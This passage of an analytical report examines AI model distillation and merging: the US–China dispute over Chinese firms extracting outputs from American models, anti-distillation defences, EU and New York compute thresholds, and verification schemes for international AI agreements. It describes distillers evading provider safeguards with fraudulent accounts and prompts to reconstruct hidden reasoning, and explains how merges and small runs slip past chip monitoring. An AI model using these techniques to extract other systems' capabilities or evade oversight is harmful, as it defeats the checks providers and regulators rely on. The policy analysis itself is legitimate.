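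These results show that one student can hold several specialists' skills, but none of them required combining two skills from different models, as Akiba and colleagues' Japanese mathematics test did. Tang and Yang's tables would allow a clean test of this. One teacher knows the missing tables and another can solve branching calculations, but neither can solve a branching calculation that uses the missing tables. Tang and Yang distilled from one teacher at a time, so they didn't test whether a student of both could. The two kinds of training changed the student's weights in nearly perpendicular directions, which makes a combination plausible, though perpendicular directions alone didn't prevent interference in the merging experiments.

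## The 2024–2026 dispute over distillation of American models by Chinese companies

Since early 2025, American AI companies have accused Chinese competitors of distilling their models without permission. The teachers in this dispute are hosted models, whose weights customers never receive, whereas most of the teachers in the distillation experiments were open models or belonged to the student's developer. Distillation isn't illegal, and American companies routinely distil their own models. But OpenAI and Anthropic place restrictions on using their models' output to train competing models, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which carries a Reuters investigation.

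### From R1 to the summer of 2026

The Taipei Times (2026) reported that OpenAI began raising concerns privately shortly after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. By 29 January, OpenAI had said publicly that DeepSeek may have "inappropriately" used its models' output, according to an Axios headline cited in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (2026). Nathan Lambert, an American researcher who works on open models, writes in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that OpenAI hid its models' reasoning traces from customers and accused DeepSeek of getting around this. DeepSeek's paper on R1 acknowledges that the web pages in its base model's pre-training data contained many answers from OpenAI's models, but says the company did not deliberately add such answers in the final phase of pre-training.

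The developers made more detailed accusations in February 2026. In a memo to a committee of the US House of Representatives, OpenAI said that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect its models' answers automatically and had disguised where their requests came from. DeepSeek did not immediately respond to Reuters. Google described a 100,000-query attack on its Gemini models, according to the national security publication Lawfare.

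The most specific figures are in Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges, each a request and Claude's reply, through about 24,000 accounts that it calls fraudulent. It attributed them to the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. According to Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, Anthropic accused Alibaba in June of running a larger campaign from 22 April to 5 June through more than 25,000 accounts. The last column of the table assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, Lambert's range for Moonshot and MiniMax.

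| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Rough number of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | 1.5–4 billion |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | 34–85 billion |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | 130–325 billion |
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | 290–720 billion |

The first three companies mostly sought Claude's skills in reasoning, programming and using software tools. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers, and those grades could serve as rewards in reinforcement learning. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to that model within 24 hours.

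Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from technical records of the requests, and that some of those records led to individual researchers. Outsiders can't check the records, and Anthropic has an interest in the outcome because it competes with the accused companies and supports American limits on chip exports to China.

Michael Kratsios, director of the White House's science and technology office, took up the accusation in a memo on 23 April. He argued that models built on distilled abilities may not hold up as companies get better at detecting the practice, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai attributes the campaign against distillation to American unease about China's progress, especially in open models. When American officials raised the matter at talks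 in Chengdu in July, Chinese regulators defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against theft of intellectual property but made no concrete commitments, a US official told Reuters.

### The advisory of 8 September 2026

Three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, made more detailed allegations in September in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu) of extracting billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, partly through intermediaries that concealed who the customers were. The agencies think the Chinese government probably knew. Their most far-reaching claim is that distillation is the core of these companies' development strategy and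 "not merely a supplement".

"Billions of tokens" could describe very different amounts. Four billion would be about the size of the collection DeepSeek used to train R1's student models, while the estimates in the table total at least 450 billion for Claude alone.

China's foreign ministry replied the next day. Its spokesperson, Mao Ning, urged the United States to stop making unfounded accusations and said that China's AI came from "high-level technological self-reliance". DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond to requests for comment, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). On 10 September, Stan (2026) pointed out in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* that the ministry had not addressed any of the claims about individual companies, and that the companies were not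 publicly known to have done so either. This leaves the details uncontested, though it isn't an admission. A week later, Martindale (2026) reported in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that China had also warned of "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain its models.

The US government has so far responded mainly with proposals and limits on computing power. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the government had not put any company on the Entity List, its main trade blacklist, over distillation. Later that month, members of both parties in Congress proposed a bill to develop federal guidance on defending against distillation (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19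 November restricts Chinese companies' access to large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips in overseas data centres.

### Problems with the advisory's dates

According to the advisory, DeepSeek used twelve American models to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025. But most of the twelve came out after R1, which was released on 20 January 2025. The agencies may be using "R1" and "V3" to mean whole families of models, because DeepSeek released several updated versions under both names. The table shows when each listed model first became available to DeepSeek, except "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", which don't exactly match the name of any OpenAI release.

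| DeepSeek version | Released | Listed models released since the previous version |
|---|---|---|
| V3 | 26 December 2024 | GPT-4, GPT-4o |
| R1 | 20 January 2025 | None |
| V3-0324 | 24 March 2025 | Claude 3.7 |
| R1-0528 | 28 May 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews, Claude Sonnet 4 |
| V3.1 | 21 August 2025 | Grok 4, Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 |
| V3.2 | 1 December 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

So later versions could explain the list of models, but not the end date. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, which barely counts as mid-2025. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 29 September, so DeepSeek could have used it for V3.2 but not by mid-2025. Either the period or the list must be wrong.

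This means the original R1, which started the dispute, could have learned from only a few of the oldest models on the list, though this doesn't rule out the distillation.

The agencies allege that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, but here too the timing is tight. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). Lambert, in *How distillation is used today*, concludes from the timing that Fable 5 probably had no effect. The claim could still be true, because five weeks would be long enough for a late round of fine-tuning (s1's took 26 minutes), but such a round could hardly have produced most of the model's abilities.

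Moonshot also allegedly distilled GPT-oss-20b. OpenAI published that model's weights, so Moonshot would not have needed unauthorised access to use it.

### How much distillation explains

The most easily checked evidence comes from Chinese researchers' own publications. Reuters reviewed more than 300 papers, patents, corporate disclosures and government documents. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described turning about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 into training examples for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. In April 2025, Alibaba's researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material for smaller Qwen models. These papers show that Chinese developers train on American models' output, but they don't show how much of a leading model's ability comes from it.

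People close to the dispute disagree about how much distillation explains Chinese models' progress. A US official told Reuters that industrial-scale distillation is the main reason these models have narrowed the gap with American ones. In a joint report of 20 November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's committee on China concluded that much of the apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations told Reuters that distillation was only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

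*Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by the independent research group Epoch AI, compares three ways in which companies with a tenth of the leaders' computing power might keep up, and finds distillation the most promising. Results from models distilled from R1 suggest that distillation can reduce the pre-training computation needed for a given score on GPQA Diamond several-fold, and far more on mathematics. Epoch AI guesses that the saving across a broad range of skills is several-fold. A threefold saving would shrink a tenfold disadvantage in computing power to about 3.3-fold. Epoch AI describes its evidence as patchy and notes that distilled models may do better on popular tests than in general use.

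Lambert is more sceptical. In February 2026, he judged that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect on its next model, but that the data Moonshot and MiniMax had collected could meaningfully improve theirs. For comparison, the fine-tuning dataset for his own team's Olmo 3 had about 20 billion tokens. He still didn't consider distillation crucial, because the best models now need large-scale reinforcement learning on their own attempts, and training on another model's answers can't replace that. By mid-2026 he thought distillation was becoming less important, though it could still help a company enter a subject in which American models were far ahead. Beren (2026) agrees that distillation helps get a model's reasoning started but doubts that Chinese companies would suffer much without it.

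The number of exchanges alone doesn't show how much a company gained from them. The s1 experiment greatly improved a model's mathematics with only 1,000 examples, so 150,000 exchanges could be plenty for one skill. But s1 started from an ordinary chat model, and a company that had already built a strong reasoning model would probably gain much less from the same data.

Similar writing styles are further, though limited, evidence of distillation. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, asked AI models which company's model had written a text. Claude Opus 5.5 was right for 98 percent of texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, but no model was right for more than 35 percent of texts from the other eight developers' models. The models usually mistook Kimi K3's texts for Claude's and those of Alibaba's Qwen3.8 models for GPT's. Desai and colleagues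 mention distillation as a possible reason. The likeness makes it more probable that the Chinese models had trained on texts written by Claude and GPT, whether their developers collected them deliberately or found them on the web, but it is only weak evidence of where the models' abilities came from.

A better test would be what happens when a company loses access to its teacher models, and something like this may have happened in autumn 2026. Z.AI planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November but did not. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites an anonymous source who blamed this partly on increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. But on 23 November, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, a model with 750 billion parameters that the company says matches models with 2 to 3 trillion. According to the blog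 Interconnected, losing distillation would be a temporary setback and would hurt independent developers more than large technology companies with their own data.

Distillation therefore probably helps Chinese companies catch up faster and more cheaply, especially in subjects new to them. The public evidence doesn't support the agencies' claim that distillation is the core of the companies' strategy.

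### Defences and their costs

American companies have tried several ways to make distillation harder. One is to monitor how customers use a model. A single request from a distiller may look ordinary, so Anthropic looks for very large numbers of similar requests from coordinated accounts, aimed at the same few skills. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) told the US Senate in April that companies' monitoring for misuse had "mixed success", and that they had to weigh prevention against easy access to their products. Some measures also inconvenience legitimate customers. Anthropic now checks identities more strictly for educational accounts, security researchers and start-ups, because distillers had often posed as such customers.

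A company can also give suspected distillers a weaker model. According to *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, Claude Fable 5 was released with this safeguard, and users were told each time it was applied. Customers suspected by mistake got a worse answer but knew why.

Hiding or summarising a model's reasoning traces removes the most valuable training material. Lambert writes that data without the original reasoning would be very hard to train on. Google at first showed customers Gemini's traces and then hid them, probably because it feared distillation. The s1 researchers had used those traces in their experiment, so hiding them also deprived academic researchers of a useful source. Hiding traces isn't a complete defence, because Anthropic found DeepSeek and Moonshot trying to make Claude reconstruct its reasoning.

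In October 2026, Anthropic introduced a further measure, "preserved thinking", which limits customers' ability to change earlier parts of a conversation. Anthropic warns that some customers may have to adjust their software, such as programs that shorten long conversations to save tokens.

The advisory recommends a more aggressive defence, subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers to make them less useful as training data. An innocent customer could then receive worse answers without knowing it. Anthropic has already had to apologise for safeguards that users couldn't see. Fable 5 originally had some that concerned the development of advanced language models, and the apology came within days. Anthropic explained that visible safeguards take longer to make robust because users can probe them, while invisible ones can be narrower and cause few false alarms. It nevertheless called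 its choice the wrong trade-off (quoted in Willison, 2026).

Published tests give some reason to doubt that such defences last. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* concludes that further training with reinforcement learning can undo their effect on a student model. That would be a serious weakness here, since Lambert describes the Chinese companies' reinforcement learning systems as excellent.

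The agencies also want American companies to share information, because a distiller can spread its requests across several companies and cloud services so that none sees the whole pattern. Anthropic already shares technical indicators with other developers, cloud providers and the authorities. Wider sharing would probably give competitors and the government more information about ordinary customers.

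Lambert thinks it is almost impossible to stop distillation completely while companies sell broad access to their models. A company could keep its strongest models for itself or selected customers, as Epoch AI points out, but it would lose much of the income from them.

### What an inspector could have seen

In the alleged campaigns, the distillers collected only text from the teacher model, without its owner's consent, through requests that could pass for ordinary use. An inspector could have tested both the American and the Chinese models correctly and still missed the transfer. Tracking copies of the teacher's weights would not have helped, because the weights never left their owner. Monitoring the Chinese companies' chips would have revealed little about the collection of answers, because the American companies' chips generated them.

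Only the teacher model's owner, or a service that resold access to it, could have seen the transfer happening. An agreement that limits distillation would therefore need usage records from companies that sell access to models, and those companies may not want to show foreign inspectors what their customers do. Such records can give early warning, however. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, which would have given an inspector time to arrange a test. But MiniMax also switched quickly to a newer Claude model, and a switch like that can soon make an estimate of what a student model might learn out of date.

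An inspector could instead look for signs of distillation in the finished student. Chen and Du (2026), in *A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference*, trained some comparison models on a teacher's reasoning traces and others only on reference answers. They measured how well a tested model predicted the teacher's reasoning and checked which group its score resembled. The test identified every distilled model, at a threshold that should wrongly flag about one independent model in fifty. But they used only one teacher, with 7 billion weights, and tested models with 3 billion. A commercial model that had learned from many teachers would be much harder to test. Even a reliable test would show only where a skill came from, so the inspector would still have to measure the skill.

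An agreement would probably allow the skills that Anthropic and the agencies say the Chinese companies took, such as programming and customer service, so the dispute isn't direct evidence about prohibited skills. Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) found in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* that training on harmless-looking outputs of a safeguarded model recovered about 40 percent of a gap in hazardous capability. An inspector therefore can't assume that a teacher model's filters will keep its students safe.

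The House committees describe a case closer to a prohibited skill. In September 2026, an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Claude Mythos Preview. Only five months earlier, Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview to selected organisations because of its hacking ability, so Zhipu is unlikely to have distilled it directly. Zhipu may have used weaker teacher models, its own reinforcement learning or both. If it relied mainly on its own training, stopping all distillation would not have prevented the result.

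## How European and New York law treat merged and distilled models

The European Union, New York and California identify the most powerful AI models mainly by the computation used to train them. A merged or distilled model takes little computation to make, so it tends to cross a threshold only if the law also counts the computation used to train its source models or its teacher.

### What the EU counts

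The EU's AI Act places its duties for general-purpose models on the provider, the person or company that develops a model and puts it on the EU market under its own name. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how it plans to apply those duties. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

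Under the EU AI Act, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Its provider must document it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Above 10²⁵ FLOP, the Act presumes that the model also poses a systemic risk, which roughly means it is among the most advanced and could do harm on a large scale. The provider must then also evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Open-source models without systemic risk are exempt from the documentation requirement. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

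For the lower threshold, a developer counts only the computation that directly updated the model's weights. The total for the upper threshold is broader:

| Computation | Counts towards 10²⁵ FLOP? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Yes |
| Generating private training data, including discarded data | Yes |
| Generating training data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training the teacher used in distillation | No |
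| Training the source models of a merge | Yes |
| Tests that do nothing to improve the model | No |

If a teacher model generates 100 solutions and the developer keeps the best ten, the computation for all 100 counts, unless the data is public. The Commission excludes public data because a developer may be unable to tell it from other public text. It gives no reason for excluding the teacher's training, which usually takes far more computation.

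The search for a good merge probably counts too. It consists of tests, but the developer uses their results to choose the new weights.

When a provider merges or distils its own models, the Commission generally treats the results as stages of one model, whose lifecycle begins with pre-training. Under this approach, the five K2-Horizon specialists and their merge would be a single model. If a model has systemic risk, its provider must keep assessing it through every later stage. This is a sensible answer to the problem of tests that cover only one set of weights, but the approach applies only to work done by the provider or on its behalf.

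The European Commission doesn't seem to have revised the guidelines since. *EU AI Act News* (2026), published by the law firm Mayer Brown on 30 July, gives two dates in 2026 for them, but the Commission's own page gives 18 July 2025. The 10²³ threshold that Mayer Brown describes is the same. None of the recent amendments to the Act that the firm lists changes how to count computation.

### The one-third rule

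Someone who modifies another company's model becomes the provider of the new version only if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indication of this, the Commission uses the test

training computation for the modification > ⅓ × training computation of the original model

Its reasoning is that a model will change significantly after that much further training, and that the original provider could not reasonably have foreseen the new systemic risks. A modifier who doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead, which is 3.3 × 10²² FLOP for an ordinary general-purpose model and 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for one with systemic risk.

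A modifier who passes the test usually has duties only for the modification, such as documenting the new training data. If the original model had systemic risk, the modifier takes on all the duties for such models. The European Commission expects few modifications to pass at present, and its *General FAQ* describes such cases as exceptional.

### New York's distillation clause

New York's legislature initially tried to cover distillation directly. As passed in June 2025, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), or RAISE Act, applied to "frontier models", which were either models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a computing cost above $100 million or models distilled from them at a computing cost above $5 million. Only the final training run counted towards the cost, at average American cloud prices.

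Developers covered by the Act had to publish a safety protocol, and they could not release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as a hundred deaths from a biological weapon. The protocol had to describe how they tested whether someone could modify the model, combine it with other software or use it to create another frontier model in a way that increased the risk. Of all the provisions in these laws, this one comes closest to covering what a model could become after its test.

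The law firm Burgher Gray objected in *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) that the $5 million threshold would catch start-ups, such as a company with $30 million in capital that had spent $5 million on distillation. But the duties applied only to a "large developer", which had to have spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models. A company that made only distilled models, at the minimum of $5 million each, would have needed about twenty to reach that total. The distillation clause would mainly have affected the smaller models that leading developers distil from their own large ones.

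The Act's coverage of distilled models also had gaps. The teacher had to be a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so the Act did not cover a student's own student. It defined distillation as supervised learning that trains a smaller model with similar capabilities. That excluded students as large as their teachers, and perhaps also on-policy distillation, where the student learns from the teacher's scores of its outputs.

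According to Pozza, Scott and White, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act on 19 December 2025 after agreeing on changes with the legislature. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint about broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. They removed the distillation clause and the threshold based on computing cost, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) confirms. They also removed the ban on risky releases and the requirement to test whether someone could use a model to create another.

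The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) defines a frontier model as a broadly capable model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and summarise their risk assessments whenever they release a new or substantially modified frontier model.

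California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses nearly the same definition. It never had a distillation clause, according to DLA Piper (2025). The White House is urging Congress to override state AI laws, so the California and New York laws may not last.

### A distilled student and a merge under each rule

Suppose a company distils a reasoning model into Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, as DeepSeek did, using about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP. Someone else then averages the student with another version of the same base, which takes about 10¹¹ FLOP and no training. Both release their models in the EU and New York. Alibaba's pre-training took about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and these are the results:

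| Rule | Threshold | Distilled student | Merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, becoming a provider | 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 2 × 10²¹ | 0 |
| EU, systemic risk | 10²⁵ FLOP | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | 3.5 × 10²⁴ or 7 × 10²⁴ |
| RAISE Act as passed, distillation | $5 million | About $3,000 | Not distillation |
| RAISE Act as amended, and SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | 3.5 × 10²⁴ or 7 × 10²⁴ |

Neither developer has any duties under these provisions. Alibaba still has a provider's duties in the EU, but only for its own model.

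The student falls far short of the EU's one-third test. Its developer would have had to train it on about 6 trillion tokens to meet the test, and DeepSeek's collection had 4.3 billion. If Alibaba's figure were unknown, a substitute threshold of 3.3 × 10²² FLOP would apply, which is about 17 times the compute used to train the student. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) reports that the Commission's draft had suggested a threshold for general-purpose models of around 10²² FLOP. The student would have come close to a third of that, 3.3 × 10²¹ FLOP.

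For the systemic-risk threshold, the developer adds the computation for generating the training data, but not the teacher's own training:

3.5 × 10²⁴ + 2 × 10²¹ + 3 × 10²⁰ ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP

New York's original clause would have missed this student by an even wider margin. At the $2 an hour that DeepSeek assumed for its chips, $5 million buys

($5 million ÷ $2 per hour) × (3,600 seconds) × (4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second) ≈ 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP

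which is about enough to pre-train the whole 32B model from scratch. The teacher would almost certainly not have qualified either. R1 uses 37 billion weights for each token, so reaching 10²⁶ operations would take about 450 trillion tokens, 25 times as many as Alibaba used for Qwen2.5.

The merge has two possible compute totals because its three source models share a base, and the guidelines don't specify whether the shared pre-training counts once or three times. Counting it three times would give 1.05 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just above the systemic-risk threshold. Counting it once makes more sense, because Alibaba pre-trained the base only once.

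A bigger problem is who would be responsible for a merge that did cross the threshold. Imagine an open base model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and two specialists that different companies made from it with 8 × 10²³ FLOP each. Each specialist has a total of 9.8 × 10²⁴, just under the threshold, and neither company used a third of the original computation. Their merge has a total of

9 × 10²⁴ + 2 × (8 × 10²³) = 1.06 × 10²⁵ FLOP

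so the Act presumes that it has systemic risk. But the person who merged them did no training and doesn't pass the one-third test. One could argue that the second specialist's training is part of the modification, which might make that person a provider if its pre-training counted as well. The guidelines give no example that settles this. The Commission could also rely on its underlying standard, a significant change in capabilities, since the one-third figure is only an indication. Until it takes up such a case, the person who made the merge has good grounds for thinking that no duties apply.

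New York's amended Act leaves a similar gap. A merge of two versions of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would probably be a frontier model itself, because the original training counts. But the Act defines a frontier developer as a person who has used that much computing power to train the model, and someone who only merged the two versions has not done so. Cooley is more cautious and advises companies that materially modify frontier models to check whether the Act covers them. If the original developer made the merge, it might have to publish a new report before releasing the merged model.

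### Why lawmakers use computation

Unlike a capability test, a computation threshold can apply before the model exists. The European Commission expects providers to estimate the total training computation before pre-training starts, and to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross 10²⁵ FLOP. Regulators can then prepare while the model is still in training. The Commission also considered it unfeasible to list the capabilities that make a model general-purpose, whereas computation combines model size and the amount of data in one number.

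The thresholds also spare small developers. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* cites Epoch AI's count of at least 201 models above 10²³ FLOP, and another 126 that might be, which is few enough for a regulator to deal with individually. A hospital that fine-tunes Llama 3 on medical questions can be confident that it has used far less than a third of the computation Meta used to train the model.

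The Commission accepts that computation is an imperfect proxy, and the Act lets it designate a model as having systemic risk because of its capabilities or impact, regardless of how much computation its training used. This power could cover an unusually capable distilled or merged model, but only after release, because someone must first notice what the model can do.

The case against these thresholds is that they miss abilities a model gets from other models. The one-third test would have missed both s1's fine-tuning and Akiba and colleagues' merge, although each greatly improved mathematics scores. The mathematics tests were narrow, but improvements of that size in a dangerous skill would surely be significant.

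The rule is easier to defend if such changes only bring out latent ability, because leaving responsibility with the original provider is then reasonable. But a provider can't be expected to foresee a merge with a model it has never seen, or distillation from a teacher released a year later.

The upper threshold may also be out of date. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably cross it within months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it, but the Commission had not committed to doing so. Raising the threshold would let regulators concentrate on the leading models, but it would also free the providers of somewhat older open models from assessing systemic risk, and those models can still be good teachers and source models.

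### Counting inherited computation

One remedy would be to add the teacher's training compute to the student's total, as the EU already does with the source models of a merge. Every student of a teacher trained with 10²⁶ FLOP would then exceed the EU's systemic-risk threshold, even if it had learned little from the teacher and took as little compute to train as s1.

The main objection is that this would cover thousands of harmless models. A single base model can have thousands of public descendants, as BERT did, and most public specialist models have harmless uses, such as Italian or finance. Their developers would have to carry out risk assessments that cost far more than the models did. It would also be hard to tell which models had a teacher model, since most models trained on recent web text, like DeepSeek's, have probably learned from some answers written by other models.

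A minimum cost, like New York's $5 million, would exclude small cases, but it would have to be below $3,000 to cover the 32B student model, and a university student's project could spend that much. Fine-tuning on a given number of tokens costs the same whether the examples teach school mathematics or something dangerous, so no minimum cost can separate harmless fine-tuning from dangerous fine-tuning.

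The law could instead count the teacher's computation in proportion to its share of the training text. DeepSeek's students went through about 10 billion tokens of the teacher's text, compared with 18 trillion in pre-training. For a teacher trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, the addition would be

(10¹⁰ ÷ 1.8 × 10¹³) × 10²⁶ ≈ 6 × 10²² FLOP

which raises the student's total by less than 2 percent. So counting all of the teacher's computation covers nearly everything, and counting a proportional share changes almost nothing. Neither total would reveal how much the student had learned.

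Inherited computation would probably be more useful for deciding which models to test than for imposing full duties. Developers could name their teacher and source models at little cost when they release a new model, and regulators could run a few inexpensive tests on those derived from powerful models. The AI Act doesn't require most people who modify models to make this disclosure. Anyone below the one-third threshold also doesn't have to publish a summary of the training data, so a regulator may have no record of which teacher model generated it.

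## Proposals for verifying an international agreement when models can be combined

Three detailed proposals for verifying an international AI agreement rely mainly on measuring computation, as the European and American laws do. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, and fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced ones. Inspectors can count chips more easily than they can find a file of weights, which fits on a hard drive. Merging and distillation are a problem for this approach because they need very few chips.

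### What inspectors would monitor

Scher and Thiergart propose that inspectors track AI chips from the factory to the data centre, using a register of owners, site visits and security cameras, and then check that nobody is using the chips for a large training run. Tracking chips is more reliable than looking for data centres because a large run can be split among smaller sites. For example, 20 sites with 5,000 chips each could do the work of one site with 100,000. Each smaller site would use about as much electricity as 5,500 American homes, which is probably too little to reveal the site.

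One of their more promising ideas is to divide the chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones between groups. The slow connections could carry the text needed to answer users' questions, but not the constant updates that a large training run needs. But a single group would be enough for distillation. At the speed assumed earlier for DeepSeek's chips, 128 of them could train its 32-billion-weight student in about 11 hours. The search for a good merge would be even harder to stop this way, because it consists mostly of models answering questions.

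Scher and Thiergart treat large training runs as a rough proxy for danger, but they don't expect that proxy to stay reliable. If running small models became dangerous, inspectors might have to monitor personal computers. None of the paper's three example goals directly covers merging or distillation.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes that countries would declare their large groups of chips and what they used them for, and that six layers of checks would verify these declarations. Three layers are technical: security features built into the chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. Each layer should be able to show, largely independently of the others, that the declarations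 are true and complete.

The scheme covers uses of thousands of high-end chips over several months. Two thousand chips running for two months would perform about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly 2,000 times what DeepSeek needed to distil its 32B student. Baker and colleagues deliberately left out smaller uses. A hundred gaming cards have as much computing power as 33 H100 chips, so under a rule covering tens of chips, inspectors would have to check that nobody had secretly assembled that many cards. Small violations could also go undetected within the margin of error. The scheme could cover a rule about 90 percent of a leading model's training data, but it might not cover a rule about all of it. The thousand examples that s1 used would easily fit in the remaining 10 percent.

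Baker and colleagues acknowledge that a leading model might be dangerous even when run on a small scale. They don't discuss merging, which would be difficult to detect with several of their verification layers. For example, whistleblowers are useful because large projects employ many people, but one person can merge two models. One of their example rules would require new safety tests at regular intervals of training computation or benchmark performance. A merge adds no training computation, so only the benchmark part of the rule could apply, and only after somebody ran the benchmark.

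### A draft treaty with a limit on post-training

The third proposal does set a limit on changes to existing models. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for a halt to the development of superintelligence. The draft has three thresholds:

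- It prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP.
- It prohibits post-training runs above 10²³ FLOP, which includes any further training of a model that existed before the treaty.
- It requires approval and monitoring for runs above 10²² FLOP.

Below 10²² FLOP, developers would need no approval. The methods in the earlier cases all fall in this range:

| Method | Computation (FLOP) | Share of the monitoring threshold |
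|---|---|---|
| Plain average of two 32B models | 10¹¹ | Almost nothing |
| Search for the Japanese mathematics merge | 4.5 × 10¹⁸ | 0.05% |
| s1's fine-tuning | 4.5 × 10¹⁸ | 0.05% |
| DeepSeek's distillation of the 32B student | 2 × 10²¹ | 20% |
| DeepSeek's reinforcement learning on the same base | 7 × 10²¹ | 70% |

The draft defines a training run as a process that optimises a model's weights by "gradient-based or other search/learning methods". An evolutionary search for a merge would probably count, but averaging models once in proportions fixed in advance probably wouldn't, because it doesn't optimise anything. This makes little practical difference, since both are far below the threshold.

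The draft also requires owners to keep any group of more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Training s1 took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, and training DeepSeek's 32B student on the same number would have taken less than four days, so neither project would have needed a monitored facility.

The draft agreement would be more effective against large-scale distillation. For training runs above 10²² FLOP, developers would have to show inspectors all their training code and data and use only methods from an approved list. Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to approve each run in person. The inspectors would have a good chance of noticing if the data included another model's reasoning traces.

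The draft also restricts research on methods for making leading models. Its definition includes methods for post-training and generating data, but excludes those that don't change a model's weights, such as prompting. The draft would therefore probably restrict research on better merging methods. This could slow further progress, but the methods that researchers have already published would remain available.

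Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training, so they limited training computation instead, as the lawmakers did. They set the thresholds low to allow for improvements in training methods. They cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a run at the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in December 2026 would produce a model as capable as one trained with more than 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in August 2025, the date for which they set the limit. They estimate that DeepSeek used about that much computation to train R1.

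### Counting the combinations

If chip monitoring misses merges, inspectors could try to test the possible merges in advance. Suppose an agreement has approved 50 models. The number of pairs is

50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225

and the number of groups of two or more is

2⁵⁰ − 50 − 1 ≈ 1.1 × 10¹⁵

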